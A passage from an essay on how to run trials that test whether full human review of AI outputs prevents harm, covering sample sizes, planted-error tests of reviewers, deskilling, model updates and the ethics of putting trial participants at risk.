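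But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the AI and 2.0% of the others. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the AI prevented five failures per 1,000 patients, though the plausible range runs from 13 prevented to one caused. The trial found no clear benefit, but it was designed to detect a halving of failures and could easily have missed a smaller improvement. Ranji's summary, "The process improved, but the outcome did not", is therefore slightly too strong.

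Records can improve more than health does for several reasons. The software let clinicians copy the AI's suggestions into the record, which makes the record better even if the patient gets the same care. Clinicians also often responded badly to good advice. In a sample of 1,000 red alerts, experts rated 92% of the AI's advice as safe and appropriate but judged the clinician's response unjustified in 72% of the alerts. Much of what happens to a patient in the following two weeks also doesn't depend on the clinic.

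A trial of full review could go wrong in the same way if it counted signatures, corrections or minutes spent on each case, because all of these could rise even if the review prevented no harm.

### How many cases it would take

Suppose that one output in 10,000 leads to a severe failure under full review, and that the rate would double with AI alone. If p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, the number of cases needed in each arm is:

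n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

This comes to about 235,000 cases per arm. The 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size, and the 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%. The trial would still produce, on average, only about 24 severe failures in one arm and 47 in the other. If one arm had none, its true rate could still be as high as about 1.3 in 100,000 by the rule of three.

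The formula assumes that cases are independent, but cases handled by the same reviewer tend to turn out alike. The Kenyan researchers planned for this by increasing their sample by half. The same increase here would require about 353,000 cases per arm, or more than a million in total, which is slightly more than the insurer in the earlier examples handles in a year. The increase would need to be larger if each reviewer handled thousands of cases.

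The Kenyan trial shows how hard it is to reach such numbers in medicine. There were 14 deaths or hospital admissions among patients whose clinicians had the AI and 17 among the others. Two outside academics estimated from simulations that detecting modest differences in events this rare would have required more than 100,000 patients, and the people running the trial decided not to extend it.

Whether 235,000 cases are enough depends on the cost of a failure. If full review costs $3 per output and prevents one failure in 10,000 outputs, it pays for itself when each failure costs more than $30,000. If each failure costs $5 million, review breaks even by preventing just six failures in 10 million outputs. Detecting an effect that small, such as a rise from 10 to 16 failures in 10 million, would take about 57 million cases per arm, so a trial can settle the argument for costly errors but not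 for catastrophic ones.

Full review and AI alone lead to different results only when a reviewer changes something. Researchers could therefore do far less follow-up if reviewers checked everything and a computer randomly decided which of their overrides took effect, as Zalando did with prices. Suppose reviewers override 1% of outputs. If all the extra failures come from blocked overrides, one more failure per 10,000 outputs means one more per 100 overrides. Researchers would then need to follow up at most about 2,300 overrides in each group, blocked and applied.

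They would still need more than 460,000 reviewed outputs to collect that many overrides. The design also provides no evidence about sampled review. No hospital should block an override when a doctor believes the patient will otherwise die.

### Measuring the reviewer with planted errors

To estimate the catch rate, d, to within five percentage points, researchers need 1.96² × d(1 − d) / 0.05² seeded errors. This number is largest when d is 50%, so 385 are always enough if the errors are independent. Estimating the rate separately for each of four kinds of error would take 1,540.

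The rate of wrong overrides must be estimated more precisely, because reviewers could make one on nearly every output. If the true rate is about 1%, estimating it to within 0.2 percentage points takes about 9,500 correct outputs, but experts would need to judge only the 95 or so that reviewers changed.

The rate at which researchers plant errors also affects the result. If they planted an error in one of every 50 outputs, they would need about 19,000 outputs to collect 385 results, but people tend to catch a larger share of errors when errors are common. Planting one in every 1,000 would be closer to normal work but would take 385,000 outputs. Researchers could use both rates, with a smaller sample at the lower one, to see how far the catch rate falls.

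The main problem is that planted errors may not resemble real ones. A larger sample can't fix this, and the five-point margin allows only for chance. If researchers planted wrong dates while the AI's dangerous errors are plausible summaries of incomplete files, reviewers could catch 80% of the planted errors and only 10% of the real ones.

Researchers can reduce this risk by reusing the AI's real past mistakes and having people outside the project invent others. They can also ask reviewers afterwards which errors they think were planted. If the reviewers do better than chance, they may have caught some errors because they recognized them as part of the test. *Confirmation bias* (2025) recommends testing whether extra time helps or hurts people who start with the wrong belief about an answer. A reviewer who has just read a convincing error is in that position, so the trial should give some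 reviewers more time to check.

A rough estimate of the catch rate is sometimes enough. The insurer's staff needed to catch about 7% of its $5 million errors for review to break even. If they caught 60% of a varied set of planted errors, the insurer should stop reviewing only if they caught real errors less than one-eighth as often. A result of 8% would be too close to the break-even rate to settle much.

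### A longer test of skill

The harm trial might last a year, but it wouldn't show whether review keeps people able to work without AI. To test that, researchers would need to follow three groups: people who review AI output, people who keep doing the work themselves, and people who do neither. Everyone would take the same kind of test without AI at the start, after six months and after a year. A fourth group could review AI output and also decide a few cases from scratch each week, to see whether scheduled practice works better.

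Wang and Baiocchi define a "skilling effect" as the difference in performance between someone who has just lost an algorithm after using it for a while and someone who never had it. A negative effect means deskilling. Measuring it requires a sample of people, not hundreds of thousands of cases. Suppose everyone is tested on 100 cases and their scores have a standard deviation of seven percentage points (an invented figure). With 31 people per group, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point loss.

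This arm could also test whether planted errors protect skill. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) argues that people may learn less from an assistant that is always right than from one known to make mistakes, because they have less reason to check it. The theory predicts that people learn the same amount from a genuine check whatever prompted it, provided they get correct feedback. If so, reviewers who meet planted errors should keep more skill than those who don't, but only if the errors make them check more.

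### What if the AI changes first?

An AI can be out of date before a long trial ends. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, interviewed 16 experts who had run, or were running, experiments on how AI affects people's performance. Some of the models they studied had changed in the middle of a study. Researchers can avoid this by keeping one version of the AI throughout, but the result may then apply to a version that nobody uses any more. People who were supposed to work without AI could also easily get it elsewhere, and the median study the experts discussed had only 110 participants.

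*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) offers a partial solution. In the fact-checking experiment that Moehring described to Krass in an interview, the researchers measured how often 1,501 people correctly judged a statement at each level of confidence reported by GPT-4o. They used this curve to predict the accuracy of five ways of dividing the work between people and the AI. In a second experiment, every prediction was within 1.6 percentage points of the measured accuracy.

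GPT-4o alone would have been right 73.3% of the time, and people who saw its estimates were right 73.5% of the time. The policy with the highest predicted accuracy, 75.1%, let the AI decide when it was confident and gave people the other cases.

Researchers can combine the same curve with a newer model's confidence levels to forecast results without testing anyone again. In the forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, the best division of work still gave people some cases but was only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone. This supports the critics on ordinary accuracy. But the forecast assumes that people would respond to a confident new model as they did to GPT-4o, and it relies on questions about Wikipedia facts, where a wrong answer doesn't injure anyone. The method would help researchers update a trial's results for ordinary errors, but not for rare severe ones.

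### Findings that should change minds

Part of the dispute depends on whether reviewers' mistakes can be corrected. In the model in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, AI alone is never the best choice if people correctly combine the AI's information with their own. If they keep double-counting information they share with the AI, AI alone is better once the AI is capable enough. Both sides should therefore want to know whether training stops reviewers from double-counting. The model leaves out the cost of review, so even reviewers who combine information correctly might not be worth paying for.

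The table lists what each side should accept if a trial produced a given result. Both sides should agree on the thresholds before seeing the data.

| Finding | Who should change their mind | What they should accept |
|---|---|---|
| Under normal load, reviewers catch most realistic severe errors, even when these are rare | Critics | Full review is worth its cost where such errors are expensive enough and nothing cheaper stops them |
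| Reviewers catch almost none of those errors | Defenders | Full review offers little protection against rare failures, so limits on the AI's actions matter more |
| Wrong overrides do more harm than catches prevent | Defenders | Reviewers should lose the power to override, or keep it only for cases where they have information the AI lacks |
| Sampled review leads to no more harm than full review, within a margin set in advance | Defenders | Checking the remaining outputs is a waste of time |
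| AI alone leads to clearly more harm than full review | Critics | The AI isn't yet reliable enough for this task, even if it beats people on tests |
| Reviewers lose unaided skill as fast as people who stop doing the work | Defenders | Keeping skill alive requires scheduled practice, not review |
| Reviewers keep nearly as much skill as people who do the work themselves | Critics | Skill is a real benefit of review, to compare with the cost of practising in other ways |
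| Training stops reviewers from overruling correct answers, and the effect lasts | Critics | Some of the harm comes from poor training, not from human review itself |

A result for one task wouldn't settle the others.

### What no trial can settle

A trial can measure how many errors full review adds or removes, but not how much accountability is worth. Suppose that full review of insurance claims leads to five more wrong decisions in every 10,000 than AI alone, but that everyone who loses a claim can question the person who decided it. A survey could measure how many customers would accept that trade-off. It couldn't establish whether the insurer owes an explanation to customers who want one, or whether providing it justifies the harm to the people affected by the five extra errors.

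The experiment would also put people at risk. If using AI alone doubles the rate of severe failures from one to two in 10,000, about 24 more people in a group of 235,000 will suffer one. Stopping the trial early could reduce that number, but the first few failures would be weak evidence that AI alone is worse. Wrong overrides and delays may also harm people in the full-review group.

Most of the benefit would go to future patients and companies that sell AI, while the people in the trial would take the risk. Training doctors already involves a similar exchange. *Statistical Tests for Replacing Human Decision Makers with Algorithms* (2023) points out that letting junior doctors make imperfect decisions may harm current patients but produce better senior doctors for future ones. Researchers can ask for consent, compensate anyone who is harmed and begin with reversible decisions, but these steps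 don't determine how much risk it is fair to ask people to take for others' benefit.
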